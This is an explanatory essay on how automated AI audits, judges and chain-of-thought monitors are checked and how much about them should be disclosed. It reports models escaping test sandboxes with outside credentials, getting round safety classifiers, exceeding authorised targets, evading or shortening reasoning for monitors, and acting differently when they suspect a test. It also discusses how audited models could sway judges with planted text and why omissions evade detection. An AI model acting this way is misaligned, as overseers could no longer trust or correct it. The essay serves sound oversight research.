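A benchmark is also a checker, because it gives a model tasks and marks the results, usually with a script or a judge model. If its answer key is wrong, it will mark good work as bad. In 2026, two research teams released AI tools that look for such defects.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, marking script and description of the computer environment, and has it look for contradictions between them. In one task, for example, the instructions asked for a list of drugs written as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the marking script looked for the drugs' names, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed.

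That task came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. BenchGuard helped find 12 defects in the set, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. The tool can therefore find real defects that people have missed, but we can't tell from these results what share of all defects it finds, because the list includes only those that came up during the audit.

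A second benchmark, BIXBench, provides a better test of sensitivity. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks without using BenchGuard, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly. Five models from three companies together identified 20, for under $15 in total. Their individual success rates imply that they would have found about 23 together if they had missed issues independently. The sample is small, but the shortfall suggests that some issues are hard for all current models.

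Pooling the models' findings also left somebody with 383 to sort through, many of them duplicates. Only 38.7% of the best model's findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an expert's revision, or 67.7% if partial matches are included. These percentages measure agreement with the experts, who had missed things too, so they don't show how many findings were correct. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts hadn't recorded it, so the finding counted as a mismatch.

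Tu and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether each finding matched an expert's revision, so they needed to check the judge too. They read every exact match behind the figure of 20 and found no errors. The checking could reasonably stop there, because comparing two short descriptions of a defect is far easier than finding the defect.

The other tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, works on a much larger scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged at least one major issue, defined as one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was highest, at 42.2%, in safety and alignment benchmarks, where marking problems, such as unreliable judge models, were the most common type of issue.

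The team reviewed 56 of the tool's major findings by hand, drawn from 12 well-known benchmarks. It fully upheld 73% of them, or 91% if partly correct findings count. The 95% interval for the 73% figure is about 60% to 83%. In a separate sample of 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the team fully upheld 92%. For that benchmark, the tool could also read records of models attempting the tasks.

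A check by outsiders carries more weight because they had no stake in the tool's success. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 issues, and the tool identified 14 of them exactly. The tool's 42.2% figure for safety benchmarks has less support, because it is the tool's own count and the reviewed sample wasn't designed to measure accuracy on safety benchmarks. The figure is a good reason to inspect those benchmarks, but it is not an established defect rate.

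Neither tool can check an audit by Petri. BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversation, and Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with inherently subjective marking. Both tools need a task with a right answer so that they can compare the instructions and the marking against it. An audit of whether a model deceives people in an invented conversation has no such answer, so planted behaviours and human labels remain the main ways to test it.

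### Petri's new owner

Giving a tool an independent owner addresses a different worry, that a developer might shape the test to suit its own products. Anthropic created Petri and used it to assess its own models and publish comparisons of frontier models. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer to the nonprofit on 8 May. Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

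Since the transfer, Meridian Labs has decided which seed instructions and scoring dimensions come with Petri and how the software develops. Anthropic can no longer drop a seed from the standard set because Claude does badly on it, and a competitor has less reason to dismiss a poor result as coming from a rival's test. The practical change may be small at first. Outsiders could already inspect and change Petri because it was open source, and the current version still builds on Anthropic's work. If the original rubric favored Claude in some unnoticed way, that problem has carried over to Meridian's version.

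After the transfer, whoever runs the audit still chooses the seeds, auditor and judge and decides what to publish, and that may still be the model's developer. According to Meridian Labs' version history, users can now also add their own text to the judge's instructions. Two companies could therefore both report Petri scores after giving their judges different standards.

The choice of judge matters especially if models favour their own company's products. In the sample command in Meridian Labs' introduction to Petri, one Claude model audits an OpenAI model and another Claude model judges the result. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests models inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, and its sample command uses Claude models as auditor, target and judge. These are only examples, and users can choose other models, but anyone who copied the second command would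 be running an audit under an independent nonprofit's name in which a model judges its own behaviour and a closely related model is the auditor.

Having independent people run an audit solves more of this problem than having an independent organization own the tool. When Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested four models for sabotage of safety research, the people who chose the scenarios and reported the results did not work for the models' developer. Anthropic still owned the auditing tool, Petri, at the time, so this protection came from who ran the audit.

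The new owner's independence also depends on its funding and governance. When it announced the transfer, Anthropic described Meridian Labs as a nonprofit but did not say who funds it, who sits on its board or whether AI developers pay it for other work. A nonprofit that depended on one developer's grants or contracts could find it hard to make a change that the developer disliked.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that also evaluates models, publishes a list of organisations that have paid for its work, although it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The list includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for OpenAI. A reader who sees OpenAI's score on FrontierMath can therefore find out that OpenAI paid for the test and take that into account. A similar list from Meridian Labs would let Petri's users do the same.

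## What is disclosed about these tools now?

Epoch AI's list of clients discloses only who pays the auditor. To judge an automated audit's verdict, a reader also needs to know about the tool and how it was used. Developers can publish nine kinds of information about both.

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Run the tool and look for mistakes in it |
| Seed instructions | See which situations the audit covered |
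| Judge's rubric | Find out what a score of 6 for deception means |
| Model versions | Repeat the audit with the same auditor and judge |
| Settings | Check the turn limit, the number of runs and the threshold for a flag |
| Error rates | Correct a count of flags, or work out what a clean result rules out |
| Transcripts | Read the conversations or have another judge score them |
| Human review | See how many transcripts people read and how often they overruled the judge |
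| Known failures | Look for the same failures in new results |

Some disclosures can substitute for others. An outsider who has the transcripts and the judge's scores can label a sample of the transcripts by hand and estimate the judge's error rates without the developer's help. Code alone isn't enough for this, because it contains no record of what the target did.

### How context changes the reading of a result

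*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for reports on AI audits, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. On the card, auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

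Suppose an audit of the charity's bookkeeping assistant finds that it hid an error in 5 of 1,000 transcripts. With no other information, a reader would estimate a concealment rate of about 0.5%. If the report adds that the judge catches only half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the estimate rises to about 1%. If the auditors couldn't read the target's reasoning, some of the 5 may be honest oversights, because accidental and deliberate omissions can look identical in the final message. If the developer has trained the model further since the audit, the result applies to a version that is no longer in use. Audit cards therefore include the conditions under which a result expires.

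Which audit the developer publishes can matter as much. If the target hides errors in 1% of cases and the judge is perfect, a single audit would find 5 or fewer such cases about 7% of the time. If the developer commissioned three audits and published only the one with the lowest count, that count would be 5 or fewer nearly 20% of the time.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information) on each subject. The reports did fairly well on what the auditors had evaluated (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid. Thirteen reports gave no information on access, and 17 gave none on selection and payment.

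All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on this last item, although who pays the evaluators matters most in those reports. The other 13 came from the developers themselves, so readers can guess who paid the staff. Practice also varied within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind had overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the audits. A report that admitted and justified a lack of review would get full marks for that subject. The survey also predates Petri's release, so it can't show whether developers now report more about their auditing agents and judges.

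### Public Petri and internal Petri

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published the code, 111 seed instructions and a judge with 36 default scoring dimensions. It called the seeds and dimensions "examples rather than recommendations" and encouraged users to adapt them and then to calibrate the judge against transcripts they had reviewed by hand. An error rate measured for one user's version may therefore not apply to another's.

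The blind audit that Treutlein and colleagues published in January 2026 used Anthropic's internal version, with about 700 seeds. The 111 public seeds could make up at most about 16% of that set. The internal scoring also included a measure of unprompted sabotage of Anthropic that would be of little use to most other companies.

The public software also differed from Anthropic's. Until Petri 2.0, it lacked a realism filter that Anthropic had already used in its audit of Sonnet 4.5, so models tested by outsiders probably saw more clues that they were in a test than models tested by Anthropic did.

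Anthropic's system cards treat its automated behavioural audit and its comparisons using Petri as separate tests. A February 2026 card lists the audit under one heading and the comparisons under another, "External comparisons with Petri". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an internal audit of 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic used Petri 2.0 to compare the model with other companies' models, with auditor models from two companies and judge models from three.

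A companion page by the same summariser gives the number of Petri seeds in that comparison as 362, but the 111 seeds from launch and the 70 added in January total only 181. Since 362 is twice 181, the summariser may have counted each seed once for each of the two auditors. Outsiders can spot this discrepancy because the seeds are public, whereas they can't count scenarios that a company keeps private.

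Publishing an audit tool doesn't disclose how a particular audit used it. Suppose an outsider runs the public version of Petri on a new Claude model and finds more deception than Anthropic reported. Anthropic may have made a mistake, or the outsider may have used different seed instructions, another judge model or a lower threshold for deception. If the results match, they support Anthropic's finding only for the situations in the public seed instructions.

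To reproduce the verdict in the blind audit, an outsider would need not only the internal software and seeds but also a record of which transcripts Bowman read and how he weighed them, because the verdict depended on his own reading. Treutlein and colleagues disclosed a good deal about the tool, including its failures, but they were describing a test that they call a lightweight version of Anthropic's real audit.

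### What recent system cards contain

Developers report on audits of particular models mainly in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses its discussion of automated oversight on how well monitors can read the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon covers similar topics. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines that report along with disclosures by the other two companies. The table gives examples from the second half of 2026.

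| Date | Developer and model | Tool | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Auditing agent and judge | Better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Auditing agent and judge | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Monitor | Rare cases of getting round safety classifiers or broken permission checks |
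| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Monitor | A substantial decrease in how well monitors can use the chain of thought |
| 22 September | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Classifiers that block cyber misuse | A temporarily wider safety margin while Anthropic works to reduce false positives |
| October | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | Judge | How easily a person could follow the chain of thought |
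| October | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | Monitor | Detection results in several test environments, with and without access to the chain of thought |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Sandbox tests | Escape rates, with a warning that the model often suspected a test |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

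Anthropic presents its audit results largely as comparisons between Claude models. This suits a tool whose absolute scores mean little, and Anthropic publishes unfavourable comparisons too, such as the one for Mythos 5.1. But a comparison over time works only if the test stays the same. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It also says that Anthropic has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. If the new scenarios count towards the audit score, the ranking is fair only if the older models were tested on them too.

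Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before release, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios and could easily be due to chance, but the drop from Mythos 5.1's 21% can't be.

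But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, interpretability research and three outside testers (UK AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design). A reader who saw only the 3.1% figure would have no reason to look for this evidence.

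OpenAI added some context after publication. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test informed by the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. How much the 0% result rules out depends on the number of tests, as with any audit that finds no problems.

Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card. According to its change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training, and how one evaluation, apparently the one behind the 0% figure, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. A model trained on material that closely resembles a test may pass it without behaving equally well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. People who read only the first version missed these qualifications,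 but the dated change log shows what changed.

Disclosures about a monitor should differ somewhat from those about an auditing agent, because a monitor can fail by never being run on the relevant traffic. Google DeepMind (2026) tracks the share of traffic its monitors cover, the share of misaligned behaviour they catch and how quickly they respond. If a monitor covers 60% of traffic and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in that traffic, it catches only 54% overall, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in the rest. A published detection rate can therefore be much higher than the share of misbehaviour a company actually catches. OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

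### Disclosures about chain-of-thought monitoring

Davies and Bearman's study, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in November 2026, is the most detailed comparison of what developers disclose about one kind of tool, monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Such a monitor is useful only if five conditions hold, and Davies and Bearman chose one disclosure as an indicator for each. The table includes their scores and their assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

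| Condition | Indicator | Score out of 25 | Disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Outside access to the raw reasoning, with details of the model's architecture | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | A set of faithfulness tests | 19 or 20 for each test | Partial |
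| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it | 19 | Partial |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning | 16 | Full |

The faithfulness tests detect different problems. Researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. They can also alter the reasoning midway to see whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning can expose hidden codes, because performance should drop if the exact words carried information that a reader couldn't see.

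The last indicator in the table, uplift, measures how much more a monitor catches when it can read an AI system's reasoning as well as see its actions. Suppose a monitor that sees only the bookkeeping assistant's actions catches 60 of 100 concealed errors, while one that also reads the assistant's reasoning catches 85. The uplift is 25 percentage points. If it fell to zero, the company would gain nothing from reading the reasoning, either because the reasoning had become uninformative or because monitoring the actions had improved.

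The researchers chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it and how likely they are to agree to publish it. They then picked the best candidate for each condition rather than the highest scorers overall, so uplift made the list with 16 points, while real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18 and were left out. Such incidents are the most direct evidence that a monitor has failed, but the researchers expected developers to resist publishing them.

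These scores are rough. One author assigned them, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Only scores of 1 and 5 were defined, so a one-point difference between candidates means little. Two of the choices were ties, settled in favour of the more direct measure.

Davies and Bearman found that each of the five indicators had been reported by at least one developer, though no developer had reported all five. They conclude that full reporting is feasible, but their study shows this only for uplift, the one indicator that any company had fully disclosed. Disclosure of the other four was at most partial, which typically means that a company reported on a single subject or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary instead of the raw data.

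The reported figures are also hard to compare. All three companies publish evidence on legibility, but they define it differently. Anthropic includes scores for unfaithful reasoning in its automated behavioural audit, while OpenAI uses other tests. The companies also test detection in different environments and give their monitors different kinds of access, so a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions at one company may be worse than one that catches 80% at another. Most of the tests are private, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results.

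A few outsiders get more information than the public does. The companies in METR's pilot risk assessment gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning when an evaluator needs it for a specific purpose. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would generally try to tell evaluators about a model's architecture when this was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

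### The disclosure about GPT-6 Astra

A monitor's published results can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. Results were significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. A detection rate measured on Sol would therefore probably overstate how well the same monitor works on Astra.

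OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encouraged it to evade the monitor. Astra could do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, and it had substantially more control over what it wrote. Gizmodo highlighted the card's finding that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It qualified this by noting that most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI had also seen no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text.

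A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't necessarily make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks and its monitor catches 90% of these cases, leaving 2 undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in only 10 of 1,000 tasks but its monitor catches 60%, 4 cases go undetected, twice as many as before. Readers therefore need both the rate of misbehaviour and the rate at which the monitor catches it.

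Gizmodo and The Stack both led their coverage of the card with the loss of monitorability. Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's claims about the model and called for risk assessments. Press reports linked the change to an architecture called a looped transformer, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this.

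Within two weeks, researchers at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind published separate proposals for tracking or preserving readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman revised their July study to allow for models whose written reasoning is only part of what they do. In October, Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 4 Argon was also "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. OpenAI's example may have made that admission easier, but Google could have planned to publish it anyway.

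OpenAI published the result but still began giving selected customers access to Astra on the day the card came out. It promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on the signal that had weakened. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to make developers preserve readable reasoning. The case only partly tests that, because the rollout began before outsiders could object, so OpenAI could weigh only the criticism it expected.

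## How much should be disclosed, and to whom?

OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor helped customers and regulators decide how far to rely on the company's monitors. It was also useful to anyone hoping to evade them, and its text may end up in the training data of later models. Most facts about an auditing tool have several such audiences, so how much a developer should disclose depends on who will read it.

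### The case for openness

The organisation that runs an auditing tool usually decides what to keep secret about it, and it may benefit from hiding a weak one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this conflict for automated decisions about people such as loan applicants. A company that makes such decisions acts partly on the public's behalf but also has its own interests. Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts and regulators shouldn't take its claims about trade secrets or cheating at face value, because disclosure is crucial for finding out whether secrecy is hiding poor work.

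Auditing tools create the same conflict. A false alarm can delay a developer's release, while much of the harm from a missed fault falls on users, so the developer has a reason to set a high threshold for flags. Suppose its judge wrongly flags 1% of faultless transcripts and misses half of the faulty ones. The developer may have chosen that threshold because it has few people to review flags, or because it suited the release date. Outsiders need to know both error rates to question that choice.

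Openness also lets more people look for mistakes. If each of 50 outside readers independently had a 5% chance of noticing a particular error in a rubric, there would be a 92% chance that at least one noticed it. The true figure would be lower because real readers share blind spots and many never look closely, but a developer's own staff share blind spots too.

People need the rubric and the transcript to contest a verdict. In the charity audit, the score of 6 for deception looked different once a reader found the words "duplicate removed" in the ledger. Buyers comparing models also need to know whether the developers used the same threshold.

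### The case for withholding

A developer that knows the test can tune its model to pass. Cofone and Strandburg count this as gaming only when the result is undeserved. Disclosing a rubric for honesty is useful if the developer uses it to train a model that is more honest everywhere, but if the model becomes honest only in the published scenarios, the test no longer shows how honest it is elsewhere.

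An evaluator can tell these cases apart by keeping some scenarios private. Suppose it writes 400 scenarios, publishes a random half, and runs each one once. If the target conceals errors in 2 of the 200 public scenarios and 16 of the 200 private ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has probably tuned the model to the public half. The split has to be random because otherwise the private scenarios might be harder.

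Companies under investigation try to evade detection tools. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in and around EU regulatory bodies about software that detects deceptive website design, such as misleading countdown timers. The practitioners said some businesses may block traffic from government addresses or write code that a scanner can't easily read. AI developers usually cooperate with their auditors, so they may be less tempted to evade detection, but a user who wants to get past a monitor is in much the same position as those businesses.

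Some details could also help people cause harm directly. A transcript in which an auditor talks a model into explaining how to attack a power station is good evidence of a fault, but it also contains the explanation. A full account of a tool may reveal trade secrets belonging to the tool maker or the audited developer. These secrets can be hard to separate from the findings. A person with knowledge of evaluators' past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, 2026).

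Cofone and Strandburg accept that these drawbacks are sometimes real, but say that error rates can be disclosed without raising concerns about either gaming or trade secrets. For auditing tools, this is truer of overall rates than of detailed ones. Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 planted faults: 70 of the 75 false statements and 10 of the 25 omissions. Someone trying to cheat the audit would learn little from the overall sensitivity of 80%, but could infer from the 40% sensitivity for omissions that leaving things out is less likely to be caught than lying. But a charity that relies on a clean verdict also needs to know that the judge misses most omissions, so the evaluator should probably publish the breakdown and withhold the specific omissions the judge missed.

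### What exposure cost SWE-bench Verified

Test items are more vulnerable to disclosure than error rates. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. A model that has seen a problem and its solution may reproduce the solution from memory, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on a new problem.

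This is good evidence against publishing the only copy of a test, but it doesn't show that publishing a tool's methods or error rates does the same harm. A model can memorise the fix for a particular bug, but it can't pass an audit by memorising that the judge misses 20% of planted faults. Keeping the benchmark secret wouldn't have fully protected it either, because its creators took the problems from open-source projects whose bug reports and fixes were already online.

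The same audit also found tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Outsiders could have found these faults too, because the problems and tests were public. If the benchmark had been secret, only its owners could have found them.

An auditing agent's seed instructions fall somewhere between the two. A seed has no single correct answer to memorise, and the auditor improvises the conversation, but a model trained on published seeds may learn to recognise the situations as tests.

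### What each audience needs

The audited developer needs enough detail to fix the fault. A score of 6 for deception is little help without an example. But a developer that receives every failed transcript also receives the test scenarios, and can train the model to pass only those scenarios. The evaluator can instead share a few examples of each fault and stop using those scenarios in later audits.

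Retiring scenarios makes the private set smaller and easier. If an evaluator starts with 200 private scenarios and each audit uses up 8% of those left, about 132 remain after five audits. Earlier models behaved well in the remaining scenarios, so a later model could look better simply because the hard ones are gone. The evaluator therefore needs to write replacements as difficult as the scenarios it retired.

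Other evaluators need to run the tool or rescore its transcripts. They can do this under a confidentiality agreement, although some may be competitors of the tool's owner, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Regulators need the authority to see everything, but they can't use unlimited material. One of Rossi and Parkin's interviewees said that regulators couldn't fine 30,000 businesses "even in 100 years". In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people who can explain the material.

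A person whose account a monitor has flagged needs to see the reason and the relevant part of the record, and to have someone review the flag. The tool's overall accuracy matters less to them than whether it was right about their case. Giving them this access carries a modest risk, because many explanations together could reveal the monitor's threshold.

The public mostly needs to know how often the tool is wrong, what it didn't test, and who controls it. Anything published on the open web can also end up in future models' training data unless developers filter it out. Some benchmark makers add a unique string to their files so that developers can find and exclude them. This works only if developers cooperate, and a blog post that paraphrases a scenario won't contain the string.

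A model might behave differently if it knows about its evaluators. The nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied what it told them about the person they were talking to. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but the visible reasoning of newer models no longer did. The experiment doesn't show where the models learned to make this distinction, but it gives evaluators a reason not to publish the exact names and personas their auditing agents use.

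### An illustration

Suppose a company sells a tool that audits AI bookkeeping assistants before release and then monitors them in use. If the monitor flags a session at a charity, the tool freezes the charity's payments until someone has checked the session. The company has 200 practice scenarios and 200 private ones. The tool and the entries below are invented to show one reasonable way to divide the information.

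| Item | Assistant's developer | Other evaluators | Regulator | Charity with frozen payments | Public and future models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method, model versions, rubric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in plain language | Yes |
| Error rates, overall and by broad kind of fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practice scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private scenarios | Once retired | In confidence | Yes | Once retired | Once retired |
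| Audit transcripts | Examples of each fault | Random sample, in confidence | Yes | Published examples | Examples without harmful details |
| Records of live sessions | Flagged sessions, without names | Sample without names, in confidence | When investigating | Its own session | No |
| Exact threshold for a freeze | No | In confidence | Yes | Reason for its own freeze | No |
| Source code | No | May run it but not copy it | May inspect it | No | No |

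The last row is the easiest to dispute. Publishing Petri's code has not made the tool useless, so a company that withholds its code should have to explain what harm publication would do. Keeping scenarios private is easier to justify, because their value depends on the developer not having seen them. There is also good reason to keep the threshold secret, since a developer that knew a freeze required a score of 8 could train its assistant to stay at 7.

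### Tiered disclosure

The table is an example of tiered disclosure. For tools that detect deceptive design, Rossi and Parkin similarly recommend making summaries public and restricting access to technical details. They also suggest publishing the methods while protecting sensitive data and customised algorithms.

The researchers, rather than the practitioners they interviewed, came up with the tiers. The practitioners described needs that are hard to reconcile. Three of the nine considered open-source software essential, partly because it lets others check and reproduce the results. But practitioners also had to protect evidence from leaks and tampering, and one recommended running language models only in closed environments.

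The practitioners wanted different amounts of evidence about a tool depending on how they would use its output. When they were scanning thousands of sites for places to investigate, accuracy was a secondary concern because a person would examine each lead later. To establish a violation, they needed what one called a "bulletproof process" that a business couldn't challenge. The same distinction is useful in AI audits, where a judge that only decides which transcripts people read first needs less outside scrutiny than one whose score can block a release.

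Legal proceedings limit how long a tier can stay closed. The practitioners said that if a business appeals, all the data has to be open to external review. A regulator that expects to fine a developer based on an automated audit therefore can't count on keeping the tool's details secret from that developer. The regulator might do better to find the fault with the secret tool, then reproduce it in a way it can show in court.

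These findings come from a small group that the researchers recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and none of the interviews concerned audits of AI models. The interviews took place between January and April 2025, so some of the practitioners' distrust of language models may have been about weaker systems than those now available, although one practitioner was already surprised that a model had found more possible violations than staff had.

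Under any tiered system, the public has to rely on the people in the upper tiers. If a regulator sees everything but announces only that the tool is "satisfactory", the public learns very little. Reporting that the tool caught 41 of the 50 known faults the regulator tested it on would be far more informative, and would reveal none of the faults.

Someone also has to decide which tier each item belongs to. If the audited company decides, the conflict of interest returns. Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages, with the burden of proof shifting to the company. Everyone first sees the error rates. If these look suspicious, for instance if a tool rarely raises false alarms but misses half of all faults, the company has to explain why. If it can't, it has to disclose more. This avoids a dispute over every document. But the company could report misleading error rates, so someone independent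 still has to measure or check them.

### Proving which tool ran

Tiered disclosure leaves outsiders unsure whether an evaluator used the tool it described. Remote attestation can provide some of that proof without revealing the tool's contents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this method for public agencies that use an AI model to help score funding applications. Applicants want proof that the agency used the declared model and rubric, but if they could read the rubric, they might tailor their applications to the model instead of proposing good research.

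The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one word of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash. For an AI judge, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluator loads the judge, rubric and settings into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read.
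2. The processor calculates a hash of what the evaluator loaded.
3. An outside verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a report with that number and the hash, signed with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the number and whether the hash matches the approved version. The fresh number prevents the evaluator from reusing an old report.

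Bicakci's system then produces a signed and timestamped record that links the tool's hash, the input's hash and the output. If anyone later changed a score from 6 to 3, the signature would no longer match.

This could solve a problem with Petri, whose users can add their own text to the judge's instructions. If two developers each attested their audits, a reader could compare the hashes, and a match would show that both used the same judge and rubric, even if the rubric was secret. Different hashes would show that something had changed but not whether the change mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake alters a hash as much as removing the rule against deception.

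The technique is already close to practical use. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in such an environment and lets outsiders verify that it is using the approved model and system prompt. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would remove the need to trust the processor's manufacturer. But Bicakci thinks they currently take far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

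Attestation doesn't prove that a verdict is correct or fair, as Bicakci stresses. A judge that misses half of all deception will still miss half when it runs inside a sealed processor. Somebody the public trusts still has to examine the approved version and measure its error rates before a matching hash gives people much reason to trust its verdicts.

A valid signature does not show that the evaluator published every result. The evaluator could release only its most flattering audit, unless it had to enter each run in a public log before seeing the result. The signature also covers only the judge, so it doesn't establish that the model under test is the one customers will use. To establish that, the developer would have to attest that model too, both in the audit and in the live service.

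Text in the input can also manipulate a correctly attested judge. Bicakci worries that applicants might hide instructions to the model in their documents, for example in white text, and proposes a filter that records anything suspicious. In an AI audit, the target writes much of the transcript that the judge reads, so it could include text meant to sway the judge, and attestation would still certify the manipulated score.

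### Who may edit an evaluator's findings?

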